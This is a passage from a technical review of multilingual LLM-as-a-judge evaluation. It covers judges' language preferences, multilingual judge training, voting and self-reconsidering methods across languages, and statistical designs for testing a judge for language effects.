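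Most judges favoured the English answer when the question was in English, but the judges differed when it was in the target language. Aya still favoured the English answer for almost every language, M-Prometheus nearly always favoured the answer in the target language, and Prometheus 2's preference varied by language. An evaluator who assumes that all judges prefer English could therefore correct for M-Prometheus's bias in the wrong direction.

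For French and Portuguese, all the judges were more accurate on mixed pairs when the question was translated into the target language, possibly because this weakened their preference for the English answer.

The paper concludes that answer language matters more than question language here too, and the equations for mixed pairs do match the text. But "answer effect" now has a different meaning. Every mixed pair contains one English answer, so no version has both answers translated. The term instead refers to the preference for the English answer, averaged over the two question languages. The paper therefore found that a judge's accuracy depended more on whether the correct answer was the English one than on the language of the question.

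### Does predictable text win?

One proposed explanation is that judges prefer text they find predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is calculated from the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

The idea comes from research on why judges favour their own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared judges' choices with people's on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two chatbots' responses. Most of the judges they could test favoured low-perplexity responses (those more predictable to the judge) more strongly than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. If a model finds English text more predictable than Yoruba text, the same tendency would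 lead it to prefer English.

To test this, Zhou, Luo and colleagues had to measure the perplexity of each answer without the effect of unfamiliar phrasing. They asked the judge model the exam question without the options, then had GPT-4.1 rewrite both options in the style of the judge's reply. They calculated perplexity only for the words that carried the answer. They left out questions such as "Which of the following is true?", which nobody can answer without the options.

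For M-Prometheus, the correlation between the difference in perplexity and the strength of the judge's preference was about −0.3 to −0.4. More predictable answers tended to win, but the difference in perplexity accounts for only 9% to 16% of the variation in the strength of preference.

The team then used regressions like those in the 23-language test to check whether knowing the language improved a prediction based on perplexity alone. It did, and the improvement was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and much smaller for Chinese. So two answers that are equally predictable to a judge can have different chances of winning because of their language.

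This is good evidence against perplexity as measured, but weaker evidence against the general idea that unfamiliarity matters. The researchers acknowledge that nobody checked the rewritten answers by hand and that errors in the perplexity values would make language look more important than it is. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, and Zhou, Resck and colleagues avoided averaging because it may hide unfamiliarity.

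Their reward models tended to give higher scores in languages where the text was less predictable, so a general rule that models reward familiar text can't explain both results.

### Why the two experiments disagree about English

Yin found no general preference for English, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues found one in most judges. The experiments differ in enough ways that both results can be right.

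| | Judge-LS | *Fairness or Fluency?* |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | A good response and its translation | A correct and an incorrect exam answer |
| Tie allowed? | Yes | No |
| Languages compared with English | Chinese | 14, including Swahili and Yoruba |
| Translator | GPT-4.1 Mini | Professionals |
| Judges | Four | Seven others |

The tie option is probably the most important difference. A judge with a slight preference for English can call two equivalent responses a tie, so the preference never appears in its verdicts. If the judge has to choose and can't answer the exam question correctly itself, even a slight preference can decide the verdict.

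Chinese is also one of the languages models handle best, so a test limited to it would miss a preference that appears mainly against Yoruba. The two experiments have no judge in common, so differences between models may explain some of the disagreement. Testing the same judges on both kinds of pair, with and without a tie option, would settle much of this.

### When a pairwise design protects a comparison

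Pairwise comparison works best for deciding which of two systems is better in one language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* cites a study by Watts and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed less with people when the judges scored responses directly than when they compared pairs, particularly in Bengali and Odia. This is a reason to prefer pairwise comparison when a judge's direct scores are unreliable.

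Even then, a weaker judge makes real differences look smaller. Suppose system A gives the better response on 60% of items and system B on 40%, so A's true lead is 20 points. If there are no ties and the judge's mistakes don't depend on which system wrote the response, then:

observed lead = true lead × (2 × accuracy − 1)

At Haiku's English accuracy of 78.5%, the observed lead is 11.4 points. At its Chinese accuracy of 74.0%, the lead is 9.6 points. A judge that is right only 55% of the time, as might happen in Yoruba, would show a lead of 2 points. On average, A still comes out ahead, but the evaluator needs far more items to be sure. Comparing the leads between languages would also be misleading, because A's actual advantage is the same in all three cases.

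If the judge's mistakes depend on which system wrote the response, the ranking of the systems could be wrong. For example, one system might keep English technical terms in its Chinese responses while another translates them. The evaluator would record both systems' responses as Chinese, but a judge that prefers either language would consistently favour one system.

Pairwise comparisons also can't show whether either response is good enough to release, and pairwise accuracy can stay high even when absolute scores shift. Nor can these comparisons show whether a system works as well in Swahili as in English, because comparing its Swahili response with its English one creates a mixed pair, where the judge's language preference has the most influence.

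Mixed pairs also need a rule for responses in the wrong language. In the Hungarian example, the English response should fail, and telling the judge to ignore language would reward the model that answered in the wrong one. Checking the language of each response before the comparison keeps most mixed pairs from reaching the judge.

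## Choosing the judge model and combining several judgements

Language effects differ greatly between judges, but choosing a better judge or combining several verdicts on each response may not remove them. Judges trained for many languages pick the better response more often than most general models of the same size. However, this gain shrinks as the models get larger, and a trained judge can still favour some languages. Combining verdicts can do harm. In one experiment, a vote across languages lowered a judge's accuracy from 58.6% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing.

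### The base model matters most

Developers make a specialised judge by fine-tuning a general model on examples of grading. *M-Prometheus* compares four base models after the same English training. On M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues' set of response pairs in 23 languages, the judge based on Mistral 7B chose the better response 65% of the time, and the one based on Qwen2.5 7B 78%. The judges based on EuroLLM and Aya Expanse, which were designed for many languages, reached 72% and 73%. Adding training examples in three or five other languages changed the Qwen judge's accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

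Judges that do well in one language tend to do well in others. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that when both exam answers were in the same language, the most accurate open judge in each of the 15 languages was either Qwen3-235B or Llama 3.3 70B. A general model that grades well in English is therefore a sensible candidate for other languages, even if its accuracy drops in Swahili or Yoruba.

### Judges trained for many languages

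The M-Prometheus judges are Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, trained further in six languages. For the training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote new questions in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, and responses meant to deserve each score from 1 to 5. The reference answers are in the same language as the responses, but the rubrics and written feedback are in English. Another 80,000 training examples cover grading translations.

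Newly written examples worked better than translated ones on most tests. On MM-Eval, a test by Son and colleagues whose main part covers 18 languages with mostly untranslated text, a 7B judge reached 64.8% with new examples in three languages, 62.8% with translated examples, and 64.6% with English examples alone, so the new languages added almost nothing on this test.

*mR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on 100,000 examples in 72 languages. The paper calls them reward models, but they read a written rubric and explain their scores, so they work as judges. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the reasoning for each example. The team kept only examples that GPT-OSS-120B graded correctly with both English and translated prompts, then removed those that a smaller model could reliably solve.

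The figure of 72 languages is misleading because 95% of the examples come from 26 high-resource languages. The 21 lowest-resource languages have 33 examples in total, and one more example is in Klingon.

The table gives accuracy on pairs of responses, as reported by Anugraha and colleagues. IndoPref is a set of Indonesian responses with human preferences.

| Judge | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval | IndoPref |
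|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 77.2% | 78.0% | 70.0% |
| M-Prometheus 14B (from Qwen2.5) | 79.5% | 77.3% | 48.2% |
| mR3 14B (from Qwen2.5) | 85.4% | 81.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84.5% | 80.1% | 68.8% |
| mR3 4B (from Qwen3) | 87.6% | 82.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.5% | 84.3% | 73.2% |
| mR3 14B (from Qwen3) | 89.2% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.1% | 85.0% | 72.2% |

mR3's training added about 3 points on each test for the 4B model but only 0.7 to 1.7 points for the 14B one. The result matches GPT-OSS-120B at about a ninth of the size, which makes mR3 attractive to an evaluator who needs a cheap judge that runs locally. Nobody has shown that similar training would help today's strongest models, which are far more capable than any of these.

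The gain from M-Prometheus is less clear. The M-Prometheus paper reports an accuracy of 68.2% on MM-Eval for the base model, Qwen2.5 14B, so M-Prometheus appears to add 9 points. But the same base model scores 78.0% in the table above, which leaves no gain. The two teams used different prompts, which probably explains most of the difference between the base model's scores.

These accuracy figures don't rule out language bias. When the question was not in English and the two answers were in different languages, M-Prometheus nearly always favoured the answer in the question's language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues suggest that it handles such pairs poorly because its training included only same-language comparisons. Fu and Liu found that neither larger models nor multilingual training reliably made verdicts more consistent across languages.

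Developers have also tried rewarding a judge for correct verdicts instead of showing it examples of good reasoning. Anugraha and colleagues found this less effective because the judge often reached the right verdict without applying the rubric. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trains a judge, Think-as-Locals, with such rewards on preferences that depend on culture.

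### Training a judge to ignore signs of translation

A 2026 successor, *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, addresses judges' bias towards machine-translated text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o compare human-written texts with versions machine-translated into another language and back, using 200 pairs in each of 30 languages. They counted only verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the texts. GPT-4o favoured the machine-translated versions more often in lower-resource languages.

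This bias could change a ranking, because the judge would favour a chatbot whose Swahili sounds like translated English over one that writes natural Swahili. The experiment is a weaker test of that case than it seems. Its texts come from a parallel test in 122 languages, so most of the "human" versions must be translations too.

Their judge, DIBJudge, uses mR3's training data but splits the model's internal representation of the text in two. One part produces the verdict. The other absorbs two signals that went with GPT-4o's preference: how closely the text resembles English inside the model, and how predictable it is from its English translation. Training minimises this sum:

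loss = verdict error + β × information kept + γ × error in predicting the two signals + λ × overlap between the parts

The weights β, γ and λ set the importance of each term. The second term makes the verdict part discard details it doesn't need, and the last term discourages it from reusing the unwanted signals. Zhang and colleagues report that their judge is more accurate than other trained judges and has a much smaller preference for machine-translated text.

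### Which language the judge should reason in

Reasoning before the verdict helps in many languages. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on Qwen3 4B's reasoning mode raised its accuracy by 8.9 points on a fifth of M-RewardBench. Reasoning doesn't remove offsets, though, as Qwen3-32B's scores in the 23-language test showed.

Anugraha and colleagues compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the response language. They forced the language by starting the judge's reasoning with a sentence in that language that committed the judge to think and answer in it. They also trained versions of mR3 on matching examples for each set-up. Each cell gives accuracy on M-RewardBench, then on MM-Eval.

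| Judge | English rubric and reasoning | Translated rubric, English reasoning | Translated rubric, response-language reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.6 / 80.5 | 82.0 / 75.7 | 75.9 / 68.6 |
| mR3 4B | 87.3 / 83.0 | 87.5 / 81.9 | 85.5 / 78.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 86.5 / 81.8 | 85.3 / 79.1 | 78.8 / 71.8 |
| mR3 8B | 88.6 / 84.8 | 88.6 / 83.2 | 86.7 / 80.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 88.4 / 84.5 | 87.6 / 83.3 | 82.5 / 78.0 |
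| mR3 14B | 89.1 / 85.9 | 89.2 / 85.5 | 87.7 / 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.0 / 84.8 | 89.0 / 84.0 | 86.9 / 85.8 |

When the rubric was translated, reasoning in a language other than English lowered performance by 5 to 7 points for the Qwen3 models and 1.5 to 3.3 points for the mR3 models. The language of the rubric mattered much less, especially for mR3. GPT-OSS-120B is the exception on MM-Eval, where it did best when it reasoned in the language of the response. It gained most on questions about language itself, such as finding homophones.

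The loss of accuracy is largest in lower-resource languages. The next table shows the 14B models' accuracy on INCLUDE, a multiple-choice exam in 44 languages. "Local" means that both the rubric and the reasoning are in the language of the question.

| Languages | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, local | mR3, English | mR3, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 75.8% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 75.3% |
| Medium-resource | 68.0% | 61.1% | 68.8% | 66.2% |
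| Low-resource | 69.2% | 54.6% | 69.9% | 68.5% |
| Four languages absent from mR3's training | 66.4% | 49.4% | 67.9% | 64.4% |

Training recovered most of the loss, even in the four new languages (Telugu, Albanian, Malayalam and Nepali). Training on English reasoning translated into the local language worked worse, and mR3 14B scored only 56.6% in the four new languages. The exam tests knowledge as well as grading, so the drops may not carry over to ordinary responses.

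Reasoning in the local language is useful when local staff have to check it. Twenty native speakers of 12 languages rated such reasoning from 1 to 3. mR3 14B averaged 2.78 for factual accuracy and 2.67 for logic, while Qwen3 14B averaged 2.06 and 2.05. Several raters preferred reasoning in their own language to English reasoning. When local staff don't need to check the reasoning, English is the safer default for a judge that hasn't been trained to reason in the local language. An evaluator can translate the explanation afterwards without changing the verdict.

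### Several judges on one response

Averaging the scores of several different judges requires no translation and reduces errors that point in different directions, but not errors the judges share. The 23-language test by Zhou, Resck and colleagues shows both cases. This table gives each judge's average score in Arabic and Hindi minus its average in English.

| Language | Aya 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | M-Prometheus 14B | Panel average |
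|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | +0.21 | +0.36 | +0.32 | −0.35 | +0.14 |
| Hindi | +0.48 | +0.60 | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.46 |

In Arabic, M-Prometheus offsets much of the other judges' shift in scores. In Hindi, all four judges give higher scores than in English, so the panel's score rises by almost half a point. Adding mR3 14B might not make the panel much more independent, since its base model comes from the same family as two of these judges.

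A panel's average score can also hide large changes in its members' scores. In the coding-agent experiment by Mahmood and colleagues, translating the grading prompt into Arabic lowered GPT-4o's satisfaction rate by 18.5 percentage points and raised Gemini's by 16.5. The average of the two fell only from 40% to 39%, although many individual verdicts must have changed.

### One judge voting across languages

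Another option is to translate the item into several languages, have one judge grade each version, and take the majority verdict. Fu and Lu (2026), in *When Languages Disagree*, tested this on six datasets with Qwen2.5 7B as the judge. Each item pairs a question with a correct or incorrect answer, chosen at random, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy for this vote and four alternatives.

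| Dataset | Single verdict | Vote across languages | Vote over repeats in one language | Reconsidering in one language | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (causes and effects) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 59.0% | 60.7% | 63.4% |
| Wino-X (ambiguous pronouns) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 72.9% |
| Wino-X-MT (translations) | 49.0% | 50.2% | 48.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% |
| XStoryCloze (story endings) | 74.5% | 75.3% | 74.4% | 75.6% | 78.8% |
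| Belebele (reading) | 62.5% | 63.7% | 62.5% | 63.5% | 63.9% |
| MMLU-ProX (exam questions) | 56.2% | 57.1% | 56.1% | 58.5% | 60.3% |

Voting across languages added about a point on four datasets and did serious damage on XCOPA and Wino-X.

Taking a majority vote across languages improves accuracy when the judge's errors are independent. If a judge is right 70% of the time in each of five languages and its errors are unrelated, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if the judge gets half of the items right in all five languages and the other half right in only two, the vote is right only 50% of the time. Its individual verdicts are still right 70% of the time, but on every item in the second half, three wrong verdicts outvote two correct ones.

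Such shared errors can arise when the judge misunderstands an idea in most languages or mistranslates the original in the same way each time. Guesses can also outvote a good verdict. If the judge is right 80% of the time in Italian and guesses in four other languages, the five-way vote is right only 61% of the time.

Fu and Lu attribute the failures to noise in the verdicts, but they don't break the votes down by language, so the cause on XCOPA and Wino-X is uncertain. Ties may have contributed if the vote used an even number of versions.

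### A judge that reconsiders when its verdicts disagree

The last column of the table is Fu and Lu's own method, a self-evolving multilingual judge called SEMJ. It treats disagreement between languages as a reason to look again:

1. The judge model translates the item to make four language versions.
2. It grades each version separately and gives a reason.
3. A program calculates the share of language pairs with matching verdicts.
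4. If the share is below 0.8, the judge grades again with all the earlier verdicts and reasons in its prompt, for up to three rounds.

With four versions, a three-to-one split gives a share of 0.5, so only a unanimous verdict ends the process early. The rubric stays the same and the prompt gains a history of verdicts, though the paper describes this as refining the judging criterion.

In one XCOPA item, a secretary puts a caller on hold, and the proposed effect is that the caller waits on the line. The judge rejected this effect in Chinese because it interpreted the sentence to mean that the secretary had transferred the call. It accepted the Turkish version and, when given the reason for that verdict, accepted the Chinese version too.

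SEMJ was the most accurate method on all six datasets, beating a single verdict by 1.4 to 6.0 points. Part of this gain comes from reconsidering, since SEMJ beat reconsidering in one language by only 0.5 to 4.2 points. It also helped stronger judges, raising accuracy on XCOPA from 82.8% to 85.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 85.5% to 88.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Fleiss' kappa, the measure of agreement between languages, rose as well. Fu and Lu give no kappa for the vote across languages.

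| Dataset | Single verdict | Vote over repeats in one language | Reconsidering in one language | Self-evolving judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 0.405 | 0.435 | 0.421 | 0.447 |
| Wino-X | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.294 | 0.392 |
| Wino-X-MT | 0.256 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.316 |
| XStoryCloze | 0.239 | 0.238 | 0.210 | 0.321 |
| Belebele | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.218 |
| MMLU-ProX | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.495 | 0.574 |

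Some of the kappa values for stronger judges can't be right if they describe verdicts on balanced parallel items. GPT-4.1 was right 94.6% of the time on XStoryCloze. Two verdicts on the same item can differ only if one is wrong, so at most 10.8% of pairs disagree. Kappa should therefore be at least 0.78, but the paper reports 0.29. Perhaps the team calculated kappa from whether each verdict was right. A higher value would then mean that more of the judge's mistakes occur on the same items across languages.

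The paper's argument that languages contain complementary information is also weaker than it looks. It counts an item as solved if the verdict is right in at least one language, and this share would rise as languages are added even if the judge were guessing. A judge that picked one of two verdicts at random in each of ten languages would solve 99.9% of items by this measure. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the languages complement each other.

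### Cost, coverage and what agreement can show

A trained judge needs one call per response and can run on the evaluator's own hardware, but its training data may include almost no examples in the language the evaluator needs. A panel of four needs four calls and covers only the languages that most of its members read well. SEMJ needs at least 12 grading calls if it runs all three rounds, plus the translations, and it depends on how well the judge translates. Using ten language versions instead of four added less than a point of accuracy in Fu and Lu's tests. They suggest training a cheaper judge on SEMJ's output.

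For most evaluators, a strong general judge that reasons in English is the best starting point. A panel makes sense if its members come from different developers and have different offsets. SEMJ is worth trying when there is a clear right answer, the only case Fu and Lu tested. A plain vote across languages is hard to recommend.

Agreement doesn't prove correctness with any of these methods. On Wino-X-MT, SEMJ raised kappa from 0.256 to 0.316 while accuracy stayed at chance. When Fu and Lu ran more than three rounds on XCOPA, agreement kept rising but accuracy fell. Disagreement is also common among safety judges, and it helps identify responses that a fluent reader should check. The reader should check some unanimous verdicts too, because an error that every judge shares doesn't cause disagreement.

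## Testing a judge for language effects

Language effects depend so much on the judge, task and language that published figures can't tell an evaluator how a particular set-up will behave. The evaluator has to test it, which takes a few hundred items per language and some help from native speakers:

1. Write questions with known good and bad answers, and translate them.
2. Have native speakers check the translations and the labels.
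3. Grade every answer with every combination of rubric language and response language.
4. Run some identical prompts several times to measure noise.
5. Calculate the effects, separately for good and bad answers.

Many researchers skip even the basic checks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* searched titles and abstracts in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-technology papers, as of November 2025. It found 650 papers that mentioned model judges, but only 49 of them also used a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", and 33 of those used a model to evaluate text. The survey also recorded how these 33 papers checked their judges.

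| Check on the judge | Papers |
|---|---|
| Human or other known labels in every language graded | 15 |
| Known labels in some of the languages | 3 |
| Known labels in English only | 2 |
| Known labels, languages not specified | 3 |
| Consistency with itself only | 2 |
| None | 8 |

One of the English-only papers built a judge for dialogues in five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, where it was least likely to fail. Of the eight papers with no check, three used judges to grade work in lower-resource languages, including Nepali and Yoruba. These proportions are approximate because the search missed papers that name a particular language without using any of the keywords.

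### Building the items

The bad answers matter as much as the good ones because they show whether a judge accepts everything. Some answers should also be mediocre, so that their scores have room to rise.

*BabelJudge* (2026) pairs each reference answer with a copy damaged in a controlled way, so the better answer is known without human labels. It tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B in four languages. A reliability score that also penalised the judge's biases differed by 23 points between Hindi and Swahili, a larger gap than in accuracy alone.

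If the test involves deliberately damaging a text, the damage must be equally serious in every language. Replacing a correct date with a wrong one usually works. Shuffling words, as Hada and colleagues did, is less suitable because it does less harm in languages with flexible word order.

Native speakers should then grade the translated answers with the rubric, without seeing the English versions or the intended labels. If they give a "bad" answer a 4, the translation has probably fixed its flaws. They should also read any translated rubric. Translating a text back into English with another model can catch a reversed meaning, but it won't show that a translated sentence sounds odd.

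*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) shows how much faulty translations can matter. Datta and Baitalik tested whether GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, penalises hedged answers ("I think it's Paris") compared with assertive ones ("It's Paris"). They used short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The judge saw a reference answer and decided whether each response was correct.

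| Correct answers accepted | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 80 items | 95.0% | 60.0% |
| Final test, 5,120 items | 99.84% | 99.92% |

The pilot seemed to show a 35-point penalty for hedging. When the researchers read the errors, they found unnatural or ambiguous templates, especially in Hindi, that the judge could reasonably have misread. The penalty disappeared after they rewrote the templates.

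The pilot also used only five questions, so each percentage comes from 20 answers. The final test used 320 questions, and the paper doesn't report results for the original five with the new templates, so the change of questions may explain part of the difference. Either way, publishing the pilot would have added a false finding to the literature.

After the repair, when the judge compared two correct answers, it still chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases, even though it could declare a tie. The rate was nearly the same in all four language varieties, so this isn't a language effect.

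The repaired test still contained mistakes. Seven of the judge's ten remaining errors came from a question whose "incorrect" answer was "Luna", a name for the Moon. A program had checked the items, but the team had not completed human validation.

### Two rubric languages by two response languages

The smallest useful design has four cells, with an English and a translated rubric each applied to English and translated responses. The evaluator keeps everything else fixed, including the language of any reference answer and of the judge's reasoning. The four cells are best run over the same period, in mixed order, because providers sometimes update a model without notice.

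The next table gives invented average scores for a test in English and Swahili.

| | English responses | Swahili responses | Change due to response language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English rubric | 3.40 | 3.60 | +0.20 |
| Swahili rubric | 3.30 | 3.80 | +0.50 |
| Change due to rubric language | −0.10 | +0.20 | |

The average offset from the response language is 0.35, halfway between 0.20 and 0.50. The average offset from the rubric language is only 0.05, because switching to a Swahili rubric lowers scores for English responses and raises them for Swahili ones. The interaction between the two languages is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, which means the switch raises scores for Swahili responses by 0.30 points relative to English ones.

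The relevant offset depends on the set-up the evaluator will use. With an English rubric, Swahili responses score 0.20 higher than English ones. If the evaluator translates the rubric as well as the responses, scores rise by 0.40, the sum of the rubric change for English responses (−0.10), the response change under the English rubric (+0.20) and the interaction (+0.30). Comparing only the all-English and all-Swahili versions would show the 0.40 rise but not how much each of these contributes.

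Averages can also hide opposite errors on good and bad answers. The top row of the table could come from these scores:

| English rubric | English responses | Swahili responses |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Bad answers | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Average | 3.4 | 3.6 |

Here the offset is −0.4 for good answers and +0.8 for bad ones, so the gap between them shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.0. This is a much more serious problem than a rise of 0.2 for all answers.

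This design still can't show whether language changes the ranking of real systems, because the translated answers all share a translator's style. To test that, the evaluator also needs responses that the systems wrote themselves in each language, graded by fluent readers.

*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* used a crossed design for Korean and English. Six small models from three providers judged whether a counsellor had followed each of 12 rules, such as asking about the client's situation before giving advice. Across all the Korean dialogues, agreement between judges from different providers, measured by Cohen's two-rater kappa, was 0.687 with Korean rubrics and 0.745 with English ones.

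The researchers also constructed 144 short cases in both Korean and English. Agreement was lower with Korean rubrics than with English ones, by 0.13 when the cases were in Korean and by 0.20 when they were in English.

The paper has no human labels, so it can't show which rubric gave more accurate verdicts. Claude models drafted the rules and translated the dialogues, and no person checked their work before the test. Two of the judges were also Claude models, but excluding them increased the difference on the Korean dialogues to 0.085.

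### Measuring noise

The evaluator can measure how often a judge changes its verdict on identical prompts by running about 100 items from each cell three times, with the settings planned for the real evaluation. If 5% of verdicts differ between identical runs and 15% differ between languages, run-to-run variation can explain about 5 of those 15 percentage points, which leaves about 10 to explain.

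The Korean test ran 36 of its cases three times. The table shows agreement between the repeats (Fleiss' kappa) beside the share of verdicts that changed when the rubric was in the other language.

| Judge | Kappa between identical runs | Verdicts changed by rubric language |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.97 | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.95 | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.94 | 15.4% |
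| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.86 | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.74 | 20.9% |

GPT-5.4 nano was the least stable judge on identical prompts, so noise probably causes some of its flips. Noise can't explain most of the flips for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which nearly always repeated its verdicts.

Rewording a rule can also flip verdicts. The Korean test used two wordings of each rule, an affirmative one and a negation with the same meaning. Judges gave different verdicts on the two wordings in 12.1% of cases with English rubrics and 14.1% with Korean ones. Translating an affirmative rule changed 10.8% of verdicts, so rewording a rule within one language had about as much effect as translating it.

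A negated rule is harder for a judge to apply than an ordinary paraphrase. One Korean rule said, in effect, that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, then marked the rule as violated. An evaluator who tests only one wording in each language might blame such errors on Korean when the double negative was part of the cause. It therefore helps to add a second wording of the rubric in each language to the four cells.

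Repeating the same prompt can't reveal this kind of error. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates the point with simulated scores for 120 pieces of writing. The formula below gives the variance of the errors that change how the pieces rank:

error = A/prompts + B/models + C/(prompts × models) + D/(prompts × models × runs)

A measures how much the order of the pieces changes with the wording of the prompt, B measures how much it changes with the judge model, and C measures changes specific to particular combinations of wording and model. D combines the variation between identical runs with anything left unexplained. In the simulation, A is 0.052, B is 0.154, C is 0.072 and D is 0.108.

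With one prompt, one model and one run, the total error is 0.386. Running the same prompt and model five times reduces only the last term, so the total falls to 0.300. Running each of two prompts once on each of two models takes four calls instead of five and lowers the total to 0.148.

Repeated runs of the same set-up had a median agreement of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single run fell to 0.74 when differences between reasonable prompts and models were included. Real judges will have different values, but the formula will have the same structure. After measuring noise on a small sample, an evaluator gains more by adding new items and a second prompt wording than by repeating more runs.

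### How many items to use

Because the items are parallel, the evaluator can subtract the English score from the Swahili score for each item and test whether the average difference is zero. The number of items needed is:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × SD / offset)²

SD is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding an offset that isn't there, and 0.84 sets 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real offset of the given size. To detect an offset of 0.1 when the SD is 0.8:

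n = (2.80 × 0.8 / 0.1)² = 22.4² ≈ 500

Detecting an offset of 0.2 takes about 125 items, and detecting one of 0.05 takes about 2,000. An interaction between rubric language and response language is the difference between two such offsets. If the two offsets are uncorrelated across items and have the same SD, detecting an interaction of 0.1 takes about 1,000 items.

The 500 items need to be separate questions. Five answers to each of 100 questions carry less information, because a badly translated question affects all five. Testing several languages also requires more items. With 20 languages and no real effects, about one will look significant by chance on average. Dividing the 5% risk among the 20 tests guards against this but raises the requirement to about 960 items per language.

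Repeats can reduce the SD, but they require many more calls. If a quarter of the variance in the paired differences comes from noise, averaging four runs of every prompt would lower the requirement from 500 items to about 410 while more than tripling the number of calls.

A non-significant result doesn't show that a judge is neutral. With 500 items and an SD of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.07 on either side of the estimate. If the estimate is 0.05, the true offset could be anywhere from −0.02 to 0.12, so the evaluator can't yet claim that it is below 0.1.

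Choosing the main measure before collecting data also helps, since a test with several languages and measures has many chances to produce a striking result. For the Korean test, the hypotheses and analysis plan were published 12 minutes before the first request was sent. Two of the four hypotheses failed, including the prediction that adding examples to the prompt would narrow the gap between Korean and English rubrics.

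### What each measure detects

Five measures are common, and each can look reassuring when another doesn't.

| Measure | Calculation | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean offset | Average score in one language minus the other, on the same items | General leniency or strictness | Opposite changes that cancel out |
| Flip rate | Share of verdicts that change with language | Unstable verdicts, even if the average stays the same | Direction of the change, and how much is noise |
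| Acceptance gap | Difference in the share of responses above a cutoff | Effects on filtering and release decisions | Changes that don't cross the cutoff |
| Fleiss' kappa | Agreement between languages beyond chance | Whether the judge separates the same items in every language | Direction of the change, and shared mistakes |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of system rankings in two languages | Changes in which system looks better | Offsets shared by all systems |

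For example, a judge might accept 60 of 100 responses in English and 60 in Swahili, but only 40 responses in both languages. The acceptance gap is then zero, but the flip rate is 40%. Conversely, if changing the language raises every score from 3 to 4, the offset is one point, but no verdict changes at a cutoff of 2.5.

The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. Tests of a judge used as a filter should measure the acceptance gap at the actual cutoff, since Zhou and colleagues found large gaps in judges with high pairwise accuracy. If average scores will be compared between languages, the test should measure the mean offset. For pairwise comparisons, *Does the Judge Prefer English?* recommends swapping the order of the answers, including equivalent answers that should tie, and auditing the translations.

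None of the five measures shows whether the verdicts are correct. The evaluator can check this by using the known labels to calculate accuracy in each cell.

### When kappa falls although the verdicts agree

Fu and Liu made kappa the main measure in research on multilingual judges. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B on five datasets of parallel items: reading questions, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue. Together the datasets cover 25 languages, with at most 18 in any one dataset. Each judge gave yes-or-no verdicts in one test and scores from 1 to 5 in another.

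The abstract reports an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, and later papers often repeat this figure. The values in the paper's results table have lower averages, 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores. Agreement with English verdicts tended to be higher for European languages. On maths, it fell as low as 0.002 for one judge in Telugu.

These kappa values may be so low because every answer in the test was correct. When a judge accepts nearly everything, the agreement expected by chance is already high, so kappa can fall near zero even if the verdicts usually agree. The published accuracy and kappa are enough to calculate how often they agreed.

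| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Agreement expected by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 95.5% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 53.6% | 50.3% | 57.5% | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 54.9% | 79.3% | 0.54 |

GPT-3.5 and Llama had almost the same kappa, but GPT-3.5's verdicts agreed between languages 96% of the time and Llama's only 58%. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.54 was the highest in the study, although its verdicts on summaries agreed between languages less often than GPT-3.5's on reading questions.

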